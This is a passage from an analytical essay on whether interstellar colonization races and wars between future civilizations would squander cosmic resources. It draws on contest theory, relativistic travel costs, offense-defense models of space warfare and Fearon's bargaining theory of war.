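Hanson doesn't estimate how much the race consumes. A slower second wave could add to the total by burning some of what the first one left, but it would reach less of the universe. Hanson notes that a wave moving at less than 79 percent of the first one's speed would cover less than half the volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

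### Selection against choice

A player in a Tullock contest stops adding effort when another unit would use up more value than it gains. Selection doesn't involve this comparison, so the value of the prize doesn't limit the waste. If burning a whole star system made a line of settlers slightly faster, that line would take the lead, even if each new system was worth less to its owner than the resources burned to reach it.

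In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the general outcome an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land. One of the hypothetical examples is a universe full of settlers whose main goal is to make more settlers.

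According to Hanson, this kind of analysis works only if there are enough generations, enough variety among the settlers, and enough stability for descendants to resemble their ancestors. Advanced AI would probably increase stability. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, can protect their goals with error-correcting copies, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. Stable goals would preserve any differences between the first settlers but prevent new ones from arising. If every probe carried the same instructions and copied them faithfully, there would be no variation for selection to act on.

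The number of generations is a bigger problem for the argument. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 30 light-years would take more than 3,000 generations, but Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches need only two or three, too few for small differences in strategy to add up. Hanson himself claims only that there is at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 percent of our descendants a million years from now.

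But fast expansion can dominate without many generations. Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) models civilizations that arise independently and expand at different speeds. The fast ones end up with most of the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones. In this model, a civilization only needs to choose a high speed once, at the start.

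Carl Shulman replied to Hanson in 2012 that patient settlers could make the same choice. He imagined two civilizations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. The "Locusts" care only about expanding, while the "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people living good lives. The Eudaimonians can race just as hard as the Locusts until they reach the last accessible galaxies, and only then pursue their own goal. Their probes must carry some extra instructions, but any probe already needs a vast amount of technical and astronomical data. Shulman guesses that the addition might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which would put it about four days behind after 10 billion light-years.

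Because the accessible universe is finite, the race ends before that handicap matters. In an endless universe, even such a small handicap would eventually deprive the Eudaimonians of almost everything. Shulman adds that chance events on the way, such as collisions with meteorites, would affect arrival times far more than the extra instructions.

This convincingly answers the claim that only locust values can survive the race. It is less reassuring about waste, because the Eudaimonians keep up by burning as much as the Locusts do. They save resources only towards the end, when few unclaimed systems remain and extra speed gains them little. If the settlers advance in thousands of short hops, little may be left by then, as in the earlier examples of repeated contests.

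### What speed costs

A settler in its own galaxy would have little need for speed if it had no rival. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) estimates that sending one small probe at 0.01c takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, the energy that sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of collectors near Earth in about nine hours. Sending the same probe at 0.99c takes about 120,000 times as much. If a settler chose the higher speed only to beat a rival, nearly all of that energy would be what contest theory calls effort.

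Some of the extra speed between galaxies is useful even to a settler with no rivals, because it brings more galaxies within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg count 116 million reachable galaxies at 0.5c, 762 million at 0.8c and about 4.1 billion at 0.99c. A lone settler would willingly use resources to reach more of them, so only the resources used beyond what it would choose without rivals count as waste.

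Sandberg works out the price of speed for a civilization that can turn matter completely into energy. Suppose it sets aside a mass M for a launch, builds probes from a fraction f of it, and uses the rest as fuel. In relativity, the kinetic energy of a mass m is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The fuel supplies (1 − f)Mc² and the probes need (γ − 1)fMc². Setting these equal gives γ = 1/f, and therefore

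v = c√(1 − f²)

If half the mass becomes probes, they travel at 0.87c. If a tenth does, they travel at 0.995c, and if a hundredth does, at 0.99995c. Going from a tenth to a hundredth leaves a tenth as many probes and makes them half a percent faster.

The fraction f refers only to the mass set aside for the launch, which can be a tiny part of what the civilization owns. One solar system, converted entirely into probes and fuel, could send about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, or about a seventeenth of the mass of Ceres, at 0.96c to each of 10 billion stars in the galaxy. Spread over the 10²² stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe, the same mass of probes comes to about 54,000 tons per star. (The paper prints a figure ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) With either figure, a settler could reach all of these stars by using one star system out of 10²².

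Stopping a probe may take more resources than launching it. Sandberg calculates that a probe braking from 0.87c with a perfect rocket that emits pure light must set out with 3.7 times the mass of its cargo. For a fusion rocket, his formula gives about 64,000 times the cargo's mass from the same speed and more than 80 billion times from 0.995c. Magnetic sails could do some of the braking, as could the expansion of space on very long trips. A civilization limited to fusion rockets would still have good reason to fly well below the speed of light.

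Friction and collisions also limit speed. At 0.997c, the thin gas between the stars would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron. A probe shaped like a needle could reach about 0.99995c before it got that hot. Dust grains are more dangerous to light probes than to heavy ones, so beyond some speed a racer would need more shielding as well as more energy.

### How resources decide the race

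If two groups start together with the same technology, Sandberg expects the richer one to win everything. The richer group can send the same probes to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group could give up most targets and send a few very fast probes to the rest, but if the richer group learned of the plan, it could shift its own resources. The poorer group would therefore need to keep its plan secret or choose its targets at random.

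An uneven race may waste little, because the richer group needs to spend only enough to beat the most the poorer one can spend. But Sandberg's result assumes that each group can see what the other is doing. If neither knows which is richer, both may spend as much as they would in an even race.

A small head start doesn't matter much over long distances, as long as the later group can go faster. A probe that leaves d years late wins if

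L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

where L is the distance in light-years and v₁ and v₂ are the earlier and later probes' speeds as fractions of the speed of light. Over a billion light-years, Sandberg finds, it is worth waiting a year to gain about a billionth of the speed of light. Rivals might therefore perfect their engines before launching, which would avoid the waste of sending probes that later ones overtake. The poorer group has most to lose from waiting, because a race with mature technology favours the richer one. It might launch early and in secret.

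But once both sides fly at the same top speed, a head start becomes permanent. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2016) studies a young civilization that can already see a distant rival expanding. A higher speed limit helps the latecomer only up to a point, because the rival benefits from it too and has had longer to use it. Among rivals on Earth, a common speed limit would likewise make it more valuable to be the first able to launch and less valuable to build a faster probe later.

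*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay about space governance, argues that control of the Sun's energy could decide the outcome before any interstellar race began, because an actor with a large swarm of solar collectors could stop others from launching.

### When a short lead decides everything

The benefit of going faster shrinks quickly near the speed of light. Suppose two rivals send probes to a galaxy a million light-years away.

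| Speed | Kinetic energy, compared with 0.9c | Years behind a beam of light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1 | 111,111 |
| 0.99c | 4.7 | 10,101 |
| 0.999c | 16.5 | 1,001 |
| 0.9999c | 54 | 100 |
| 0.99999c | 172 | 10 |

Going from 0.9c to 0.99c takes 4.7 times as much energy and saves about 101,000 years. Reaching 0.999c takes 3.5 times the energy needed for 0.99c and saves about 9,100 more years. This might suggest that rivals would soon stop spending energy on more speed. In the 2026 discussion that produced Wei Dai's two-galaxy model, one participant argued that after enough nines, adding another could not be a meaningful advantage.

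That conclusion does not follow if the first arrival gets everything. A rival that arrives ten seconds late loses as much as one that arrives ten thousand years late, so extra energy matters only if it changes the order of arrival. If two equal rivals could calculate arrival times exactly and had no limit on speed, they would be in an all-pay auction. With enough resources, they would together spend as much, on average, as the whole galaxy is worth, however short the winner's lead.

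Unpredictable delays change this result completely. Suppose each rival sends one 500-ton probe to a star like the Sun, a million light-years away, and that luck shifts each arrival by about a day, following a bell curve. Near the speed of light, doubling a probe's energy removes three quarters of its remaining lag behind a beam of light. Once the lag is much shorter than a day, more energy therefore hardly affects who wins. Applying the usual stopping condition, each rival raises γ until

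γ³ ≈ 0.28 × (M/m) × (L/σ)

where M is the star's mass, m is the probe's mass, L is the time light takes for the trip, and σ is the standard deviation of the delay. With these numbers, γ is about 70 billion. No known material could survive such a speed, but even if one could, the two rivals together would use up less than a ten-trillionth of the star.

Spending rises only with the cube root of the prize, so a star a thousand times as massive would attract ten times as much effort. In contests where the amount of luck is fixed, rivals usually spend a larger fraction of a larger prize, because they can overcome the luck by trying harder. They can't do that in this race, because no amount of energy will get a probe there before a beam of light. Even if arrival times are known to within a day, speed decides the winner only while differences in speed still put the rivals days apart.

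A speed limit has a similar effect. If dust or heat keeps every probe from exceeding 0.997c, both rivals can reach the limit using far fewer resources than the star is worth. If each sends one probe, they use up only the resources for two probes, and chance decides who gets the star. The small gains from extra speed therefore rule out large losses when combined with random delays or a speed limit, but not by themselves. A real race between galaxies would probably have both.

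### Burning what lies along the way

These calculations assume that each rival spends resources on speed only once, at launch. *Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay written in response to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, describes hypothetical probes that gather matter as they fly and build copies of themselves without stopping. An ordinary probe needs tens of thousands of years to spread across a galaxy after reaching it. A group of the travelling probes could arrive everywhere in the galaxy at about the same time, and could overtake an ordinary probe that had left 10,000 years earlier.

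Such probes would burn far more matter. To bring stationary material up to its own speed, a probe must push other material or radiation backwards. Even with perfect engines, each kilogram gained uses up 14 kilograms of stationary matter at 0.99c and 45 kilograms at 0.999c. A front of probes that did this to everything in its path would lose 93 percent of the matter at the lower speed and 98 percent at the higher one. The essay concludes that competition could burn a large proportion of all accessible resources, perhaps most of them.

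Readers of the essay objected that gathering matter would slow a probe and that detours to collect it could take more time than a higher speed would save. The author accepted that collecting matter takes a lot of energy, but suggested that probes could do it rarely enough to average more than 0.9c. The probes would then compete to make as few stops as possible, and would leave most of the matter they passed untouched.

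Stars are an even greater difficulty. A probe near the speed of light crosses a distance equal to the Sun's diameter in about five seconds, while dismantling the Sun using its own energy output could take 30 million years. Probes at the front could therefore use only gas, dust and small objects. Any that stopped to burn a star would fall behind the front.

### More ships instead of faster ones

In the 2026 discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that rivals could get a larger share of the universe by burning more resources. He thought a small fraction of their resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, though he said he had not studied the question closely. Dai replied that a rival might still gain by sending more ships, including warships as escorts.

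Competition in the number of probes is a better argument for large losses than competition in speed. Once both sides have reached the speed limit, they can still send more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, each with some chance of arriving first. If the chances are independent and equal, this is a Tullock contest with r = 1, so two equal rivals with enough resources together use up half the value of the prize.

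A 500-ton probe travelling at 0.96c uses about 1,850 tons of matter, including fuel. To use a quarter of a Sun-like star's mass in a race for that star, each rival would have to send about 3 × 10²³ probes, probably more than there are stars in the reachable universe. If chance spread their arrivals evenly over ten years, the first probes from each side would typically arrive about a millionth of a billionth of a second apart, which is too short a lead for anyone to secure the star.

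Suppose instead that a side needs a one-day lead to shut the other out, and that the two split the star if neither gets it. A rival can then protect itself using few resources, because with enough probes it will almost never be a whole day behind. Under the same assumptions about delays and the resources each probe requires, each side sends about 167,000 probes, and all the probes together use up less than a billionth of a billionth of the star. Extra probes would be worth much more if rivals that landed at about the same time then fought, because the larger force might win.

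The required lead could also be longer than a day. According to the essay on the three stages of competition, the first settlers would probably arrive at most a few years before the next ones, which is too little time to build strong defences. The less a short lead is worth, the fewer resources rivals will spend on arriving first, and the more they will spend on whatever decides the outcome afterwards.

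The following table matches kinds of race between two actors with the contests they most resemble. It assumes that both actors have equal resources and can spend as much as they want, except where it mentions a poorer rival.

| Conditions of the race | Closest contest | Combined spending |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arrival times, no speed limit, any lead wins | All-pay auction | The whole value of the prize |
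| The same, but one rival owns less than the prize is worth and the other owns more than it does | All-pay auction with unequal budgets | On average, as much as the poorer rival owns |
| Random delays, one probe each | Contest with luck in fixed amounts | A tiny fraction of the prize |
| Both at the speed limit, one probe each | All-pay auction with a maximum bid | The cost of two probes |
| Both at the speed limit, many independent probes, any lead wins | Tullock contest with r = 1 | Half the value of the prize |
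| The same, but only a lead of a day or more wins | Lottery in which most draws are ties | A tiny fraction of the prize |

Hanson's frontier doesn't fit any of these rows, because selection rather than expected gain determines how much the settlers burn. It most resembles free entry, in which newcomers keep joining a market until nobody makes a profit. Settlers similarly keep accepting fewer successors in exchange for speed until each colony only replaces itself.

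Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, mainly because a settler can draw the energy for speed from a whole volume of space. Even a γ of 100 million, at which light left over from the Big Bang would start creating particles of matter and antimatter around the probe, requires harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as a γ of 2 does. If one star system is enough for a γ of 2, the higher speed takes 100 million, or about a thousandth of the Milky Way. He makes exceptions for rivals who treat probes as lottery tickets and for routes so dangerous that only vast numbers of probes will get through. He also warns that distant groups cannot enforce rules on each other, so early conflicts could waste a great deal if the groups set out with bad rules or none.

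Dai also suggested that direct launches might become uncompetitive beyond some distance, perhaps ten times the gap between neighbouring galaxies. By Ord's count, the reachable galaxies are about 10 million light-years apart on average, so the edge would be about 165 hops of 100 million light-years away. Rivals who used up each new shell of galaxies to win the next would end up with less than 2 percent of the total, provided they could burn the stars before the front moved on.

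Another participant, apparently Toby Ord, had once thought Hanson was probably right. After looking into the question, he put the chance that uncoordinated settlement would squander most of the galaxy's resources at about 30 percent. He doubted that a race for speed would do this, because extra speed brings diminishing returns and a star's energy is hard to use quickly. He also thought settlers could reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, which would give selection little time to favour locusts, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies. He didn't know whether fleets fighting over each new system could use up most of the resources, and he said the subject still lacked strong arguments on either side.

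*3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts the chance that unchecked competition over the galaxy would squander humanity's potential much higher, at about 90 percent. The estimates differ partly because the higher one also covers settlers who pursue bad values, create vast suffering or set off a catastrophe that spreads between stars, while the lower one covers only resources.

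## Holding resources against attack

An actor that wins the race to a galaxy still has to keep it. The argument for full dissipation assumes that keeping it takes no resources. But if rivals can take each other's property, everything they own becomes part of the prize, and losses are no longer limited as they are when holdings are secure.

### When nobody's property is secure

In the 1980s and 1990s, Hirshleifer, Skaperdas and other economists modelled a world without courts or police. Each rival divides its resources between production and arms, and the arms determine who gets the combined output.

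Suppose n rivals each own R. Rival i puts aᵢ into arms and uses the rest for production. If A is everyone's arms added together, total output is nR − A. When each rival's share of the output equals its share of the arms, rival i ends up with

(aᵢ / A) · (nR − A) = (aᵢ / A) · nR − aᵢ

The right-hand side is the payoff in a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize of nR, which is everything the rivals own. Each rival therefore puts (n − 1)/n of its resources into arms. If each owns a galaxy, it turns half of it into arms when there are two rivals and nine tenths when there are ten. These resources are lost even if nobody attacks. As in other Tullock contests, the rivals would all be better off if all of them armed less, but none would gain by cutting back alone. They would lose nothing if their holdings were secure and nothing was left to claim.

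Owning more doesn't help in this model, because an actor's best amount of arms depends on how much there is to take, not on how much the actor already owns. Suppose one actor owns 1.5 galaxies and the other owns 0.5. Each puts 0.5 into arms, which is a third of the richer actor's resources and all of the poorer one's. They then split the remaining galaxy evenly, so the richer actor loses one galaxy and the poorer one loses nothing. Hirshleifer called this kind of result the paradox of power.

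The model assumes that rivals can take all output and that arms work equally well for attack and defence. In the 1990s, Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim modelled rivals who can build fortifications as well as weapons. In their model, when fortifications are effective enough, nobody builds weapons and property is secure.

### What a defence advantage saves

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, give the attacker's arms a different weight from the defender's. If the attacker has arms a and the defender has arms d, the attacker wins with probability

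m·a / (m·a + d)

For an even chance of winning, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms when m is 1/3, but only a third as many when m is 3.

This formula shows how much an owner must spend to deter attack. Suppose it owns R and spends d on defences that everyone can see, which leaves R − d to steal. An attacker's first unit of arms wins m(R − d)/d on average, and each further unit wins less. Attacking therefore never pays if the first unit wins no more than it costs, which requires

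d = mR / (1 + m)

An owner that wants to keep as much as possible spends exactly this amount when m is 1 or less. When m is higher, it does best to spend half its resources on defence and accept that somebody will attack. The table gives the results for one owner and one attacker, as percentages of the owner's starting resources.

| Attacker's arms needed to match one unit of defence | Owner's spending | Attacker's spending | Chance that the owner keeps the rest |
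|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 1/4 | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 4.5% | 10% |

If defence has a hundredfold advantage over attack, guarding a galaxy uses up 1 percent of its resources. Additional potential attackers don't increase this share, because defences that make an attack unprofitable for one attacker make it unprofitable for all. Such defences might not stop an actor willing to use any amount of resources to destroy a rival.

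Combined spending is highest when attackers have a moderate advantage. If their advantage is overwhelming, they can win with few resources.

### Peace that costs as much as war

States that coexist for a long time must keep paying for deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon modelled this in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018). In each period, two states choose how much to spend on arms and then whether to attack. A war eliminates the loser, so the winner takes its territory and never needs arms again. Peace lasts only if each state has enough arms that the other would gain nothing by preparing for war and attacking. Fearon uses the cost of those arms to measure what states lose by having no authority above them.

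Bressler and colleagues extend this model to cases where deterrence fails. As attack gets easier, states need more arms to keep the peace. The arms also make peace less attractive, since winning a war would end the need for them. Once attack is easy enough, no amount of arms within the states' means can keep the peace, and they fight.

From there, making attack still easier can raise the two states' combined welfare, because wars become shorter and more decisive and extra arms matter less compared with who attacks first. If both sides have equal arms and m is 1, one percent more arms raises a side's chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point. If m is 10, the increase is only about a twelfth of a point. Combined welfare is therefore highest when defence has a large advantage, lowest in between, and partly recovers when attack has a large advantage.

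Bressler and colleagues' examples include China's Warring States period, which lasted more than two centuries. It ended after better siege weapons and military organization made conquest easier, and the state of Qin took the whole country in nine years.

The recovery is a poor reason to hope for easy conquest in space. It is an average over both states, one of which no longer exists. It also weakens if the states are very patient, as rivals for distant galaxies would have to be. Very patient states put everything into arms once war is unavoidable, however easy attack is, though they might still benefit from shorter wars.

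When attackers have the advantage, two states that would both prefer peace may still go to war because each expects the other to attack. The average leaves out this danger. When defenders have the advantage, a state that expects an attack does better to wait. Bressler and colleagues warn that leaders have often overestimated how well attacks would work, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

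The balance can also change with how much both sides spend. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) looked at simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In each model, more investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Actors with whole galaxies could invest a great deal, but neither model covers war in space.

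### Three ways to attack a galaxy

Whether defenders would have the advantage between galaxies depends on physics. The AI researcher Beren Millidge examined this in a November 2025 essay, and Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast retold the argument in 2026. The argument concerns two equally strong civilizations, each using a whole galaxy and the best technology possible under known physics. They are 2.5 million light-years apart, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda.

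Lasers are the most frightening weapon, because the beam arrives with the first sign of the attack. But the attacker sees each target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can predict where a star will be after 5 million years, so it could hit a planet or the solar collectors around a star. A habitat that moves at random is much harder to hit. Ignoring gravity, if it changed its speed by one metre per second at the start of those 5 million years, it would miss its expected position by about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge therefore expects cautious defenders to take their stars apart and live in billions of moving habitats that carry their own fuel.

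Relativistic projectiles, objects fired at close to the speed of light, can correct their aim as they approach. They need no explosives, since at 0.9c each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. However, the target can see the launch before they arrive, about 280,000 years before if they travel 2.5 million light-years at 0.9c. The defender can then use a laser to blind a projectile's sensors and push it slightly off course, after which it will probably fly through the galaxy without hitting anything. Deflecting a projectile this way takes much less energy than accelerating it to near light speed.

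An invasion fleet would be easier to stop. It has to slow down, which takes a lot of fuel and may give off a bright exhaust for thousands of years. It then faces a defender with a galaxy's industry nearby, while the fleet's own supplies are millions of years away. Wiblin expects fleets to matter only after other weapons have badly weakened the defender.

Self-copying probes might avoid some of these problems because they need only a small payload. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, ranks them as the best weapon for war between galaxies, since they would build their forces from the target's material. It argues that a defence fails if it misses a single probe anywhere in a region 300,000 light-years across.

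That would be true only if nobody stopped the probe after it landed. The essay assumes that a probe can make ten copies every 5,000 years, so one missed probe could have 10 billion descendants after 50,000 years, half the time a signal takes to cross the Milky Way's disc. Forces sent from a central base would arrive much too late, but a defender with industry and sensors around every star could find the first probe long before it copied itself. The probes must also still work after millions of years in space and copy themselves accurately. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of an error, only 37 percent of probes will be exact copies after 1,000 generations.

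### Objections to the physics

An anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes nine objections but concludes that defenders probably have the advantage. Several of the objections are reasons why attack would be harder.

The most important of these concerns *diffraction*, the unavoidable spreading of a beam of light. By the standard formula, infrared light from a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would spread over tens of millions of kilometres on its way from Andromeda. To hit a spot 300 kilometres wide, the mirror would have to be about 100 million kilometres across, or two thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, which doesn't fit its own formula, but the objection is still sound. Diffraction hardly affects a defender, because at a distance of one light-hour the 1,000-kilometre mirror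 could focus its beam to about a metre.

A beam could threaten planets despite diffraction. If the same mirror could carry the entire output of a Sun-like star, the light arriving from Andromeda would be at least 100 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* goes too far in treating beams as useless over such distances, but they would be much weaker than Millidge suggests.

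Other objections make defence harder without reversing the conclusion. Millidge proposes sheltering behind a black hole, but its gravity would bend light around it and could focus the beam on whatever was hiding there. Scattered habitats give off as much heat as concentrated ones doing the same work, so an attacker could see them, but only where they had been millions of years earlier.

Pushing a million-ton projectile 100 kilometres off target would take about 10²⁰ joules, according to the critique. That is a lot of energy, but launching the projectile at 0.9c takes about a million times as much. Warning time is a bigger problem for the defender. A defender that first sees the projectile at a distance of one light-hour has less than seven minutes before it arrives, so it needs sensors much farther out.

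The assumption that the two sides are equally strong matters to the conclusion. A civilization with a thousand galaxies might overwhelm one with a single galaxy despite a large disadvantage per unit of arms. In the simple deterrence model, a rich attacker still wouldn't profit, but it would have the resources to attack anyway out of hatred or fear. A young civilization that still depends on planets and solar collectors would also be much easier to defeat than a mature one.

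Comparisons of weapons also leave out the output an owner gives up to be less vulnerable. If the most efficient way to use a galaxy requires large structures that can't dodge, a cautious owner has to use something less efficient. A 10 percent drop in output would be as large a loss as spending 10 percent on arms. Taking stars apart need not be such a loss, because it can also save fuel they would otherwise burn.

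Wiblin infers from Millidge's argument that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, and that wars will waste few of the universe's resources. Being able to keep a galaxy permanently makes settling it first more valuable, so a strong defence advantage could reduce the resources used in war but increase those used in the race to settle.

### Burning what the attacker wants

Sandberg has pointed out that a defender can destroy what an invader wants, for example by dropping matter into black holes or burning fuel until little is left. If an attacker were sure of this, it would have nothing to gain from conquest, so the defender would need few arms.

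In Bressler and colleagues' model, war never pays if its cost c satisfies

c > W/2 + δμ

where W is the value of whatever the two states dispute and share equally in peacetime, μ is the value of the loser's territory to the winner, and δ is how much the next period counts compared with this one. Destroying the territory reduces μ to zero. The attacker could still gain by removing its rival from the dispute, but a much less costly war would be enough to put it off.

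The threat of destruction prevents loss as long as nobody tests it. If somebody does, it destroys far more than most contests would. An owner with a tenfold defence advantage could deter attack by spending 9 percent of its resources on arms. Relying on the threat alone would save more on average only if the chance of having to carry it out was below 9 percent. With a hundredfold advantage, the chance would have to be below 1 percent. The threat is therefore most tempting where ordinary defence is weak, which is also where attacks are most likely.

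Some attackers wouldn't mind the destruction. An actor that only wanted to keep a galaxy from its rival would get what it wanted. A locust actor that planned to burn the galaxy anyway would lose the fuel, but it wouldn't regret the waste. Other attackers might doubt that a losing defender would carry out the threat, since destroying everything gains the defender nothing once the threat has failed. Advanced AI might make the threat more believable if a defender could build a system that was certain to carry it out, but a false alarm could then destroy a galaxy that nobody had attacked.

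### How confident to be

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said that people often tell him they are confident defenders would have the advantage in space, and that their confidence surprises him. If they are wrong, he warned, other actors might have to build large arsenals to hold off locusts. Those actors couldn't negotiate their way out of the arms race, because locusts like building weapons.

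A commenter on the talk estimated an 80 percent chance, roughly, that defenders would have the advantage, because things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can protect them with a small fraction of the resources. The commenter concluded that unrestrained competition with locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, but acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets.

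The 20 percent figure comes from counting everything as lost unless defence has an advantage, and nothing as lost if it does. In the deterrence model, the average loss is about 11 percent if owners spend half their resources when attack and defence are equally easy, and 1 percent when defence has a hundredfold advantage. But the commenter's estimate concerns value, so it presumably also counts as lost any resources that survive but end up with locusts. Both figures depend on the 80 percent chance of a defence advantage, which is a guess.

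The commenter also raised *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If someone could trigger it, an actor with few resources could destroy everyone else's. The commenter guessed that the chance of this being possible was around 40 percent. Most attackers would gain nothing from triggering it, but no local defence would help, so the only protection would be to stop every actor that wanted to do it.

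### When rivals live close together

Most of the defender's advantages between galaxies come from distance. The table shows how quickly they shrink, again ignoring gravity.

| Distance between rivals | Age of the attacker's information when its laser hits | How far a target moves off course after changing its speed by 1 metre per second | Warning of a projectile at 0.9c, if seen at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
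| 10 light-minutes | 20 minutes | 1.2 km | 67 seconds |
| 10 light-years | 20 years | 630,000 km | 1.1 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 5 million years | 160 billion km | 280,000 years |

Planets in the inner solar system are typically ten light-minutes apart. A habitat several kilometres wide would need powerful engines to move out of a laser's way in 20 minutes. Between neighbouring stars, however, even a small change of speed would make a habitat hard to hit. Millidge therefore expects defenders to have a smaller advantage within a galaxy than between galaxies.

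Near the Earth, it is disputed whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Satellites follow predictable paths and have nowhere to hide, which favours attackers. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance towards defence. Shooting down a few of them presumably achieves little.

Planets remain fixed targets, and the means of protecting them can also be weapons. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection* examines the worry, which Carl Sagan popularized in the 1990s, that technology for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

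A war inside the solar system could decide who settles the universe, or whether anyone does, but it would waste few resources on a cosmic scale. Rivals would waste much more if they later lived side by side in every galaxy they reached. If attack and defence were equally easy at such short distances, each pair of neighbours might turn half of their galaxy's resources into arms. If each galaxy had only one owner, the distances between galaxies would provide much of the defence.

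## Whether rivals would agree instead of fighting

In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and a prize worth 100, two equal rivals each spend 25 and expect a net gain of 25. If they spend nothing and split the prize equally, each gets 50. Both would also be better off with an uneven split than with the contest, as long as each gets more than 25.

The more a contest would waste, the more rivals can gain from a deal. In an all-pay auction between equals, the bids are expected to use up the whole prize. Each rival therefore expects to gain nothing, and would do better to accept even 5 percent of the prize than to bid.

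Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states ever miss such deals. In his example, two states dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything, so each expects $30 from fighting. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 is better for both. In general, if side A would win a prize worth 1 with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

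p − c_A and p + c_B

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the total value they would waste by fighting. It exists as long as neither side likes gambling or enjoys fighting for its own sake. Fearon argues that the lack of a world government isn't enough to explain war, because it doesn't explain why states would fight when a less wasteful settlement is available. He considers three better explanations: states may hide how strong they are, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or they may want something they can't divide.

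### Hidden strength

If both states in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Two rational states with the same information should agree about their chances, so one must know something the other doesn't. That state could tell the other, but a weak state would also claim to be strong. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about how good the Japanese army was. Russia refused to compromise largely because its leaders thought Japan wouldn't dare to attack. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claim that its army was strong, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan.

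A rational actor may also risk war knowingly. Suppose A and B dispute a region worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A strong B would win 80 percent of the time, so it expects 70 from war. A weak B would win 30 percent of the time, so it expects 20. If A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong, its best offer is 20, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects. This offer gives A 66 on average, while an offer of 70, which either kind of B would accept, would leave A with 30. So one time in five they fight a war that they would have avoided if A had known B's strength.

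Advanced AI could make it easier for rivals to prove their strength. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton suggests that AI systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report only what the two sides needed to know to reach a deal.

Limiting the report matters because a full inspection can be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country whose army has a secret weak point. Inspectors measuring the army would also find the weak point, so a strong country may refuse to admit them and end up at war. They propose a program that reveals its owner's secrets only to a rival whose own program binds it to the agreed deal. They prove that with such programs, private information need not prevent an efficient outcome, one where nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

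The proof assumes that players disclose only true information. A real rival would have to check that the copy it inspected was of the system in charge and not of a decoy. Even a genuine copy couldn't reveal a fleet that the owner had kept secret from the system. Clifton adds that a large civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that only computationally demanding simulations could reveal it.

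### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. The threat of later punishment doesn't help either, because the victim would be dead and unable to carry it out.

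States face the same problem when attacking first is a large advantage. Suppose that in the $100 dispute, whoever attacks first wins 60 percent of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $40, so both sides would still accept an even split. If the first attacker wins 80 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth $60. Each side would then need at least $60 to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to share. In space, distance may give defenders an advantage, which would make this problem less likely.

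Changes in power can also prevent a deal. Suppose A and B dispute a region worth 100, each would lose 10 by going to war, and they are evenly matched today. Next year A will have a 90 percent chance of winning. B expects to gain 40 from fighting now but nothing from fighting next year, so A could then demand the whole region. A might promise to share it, but B knows that A could take back anything it gave. B therefore attacks now, although both would prefer a lasting even split.

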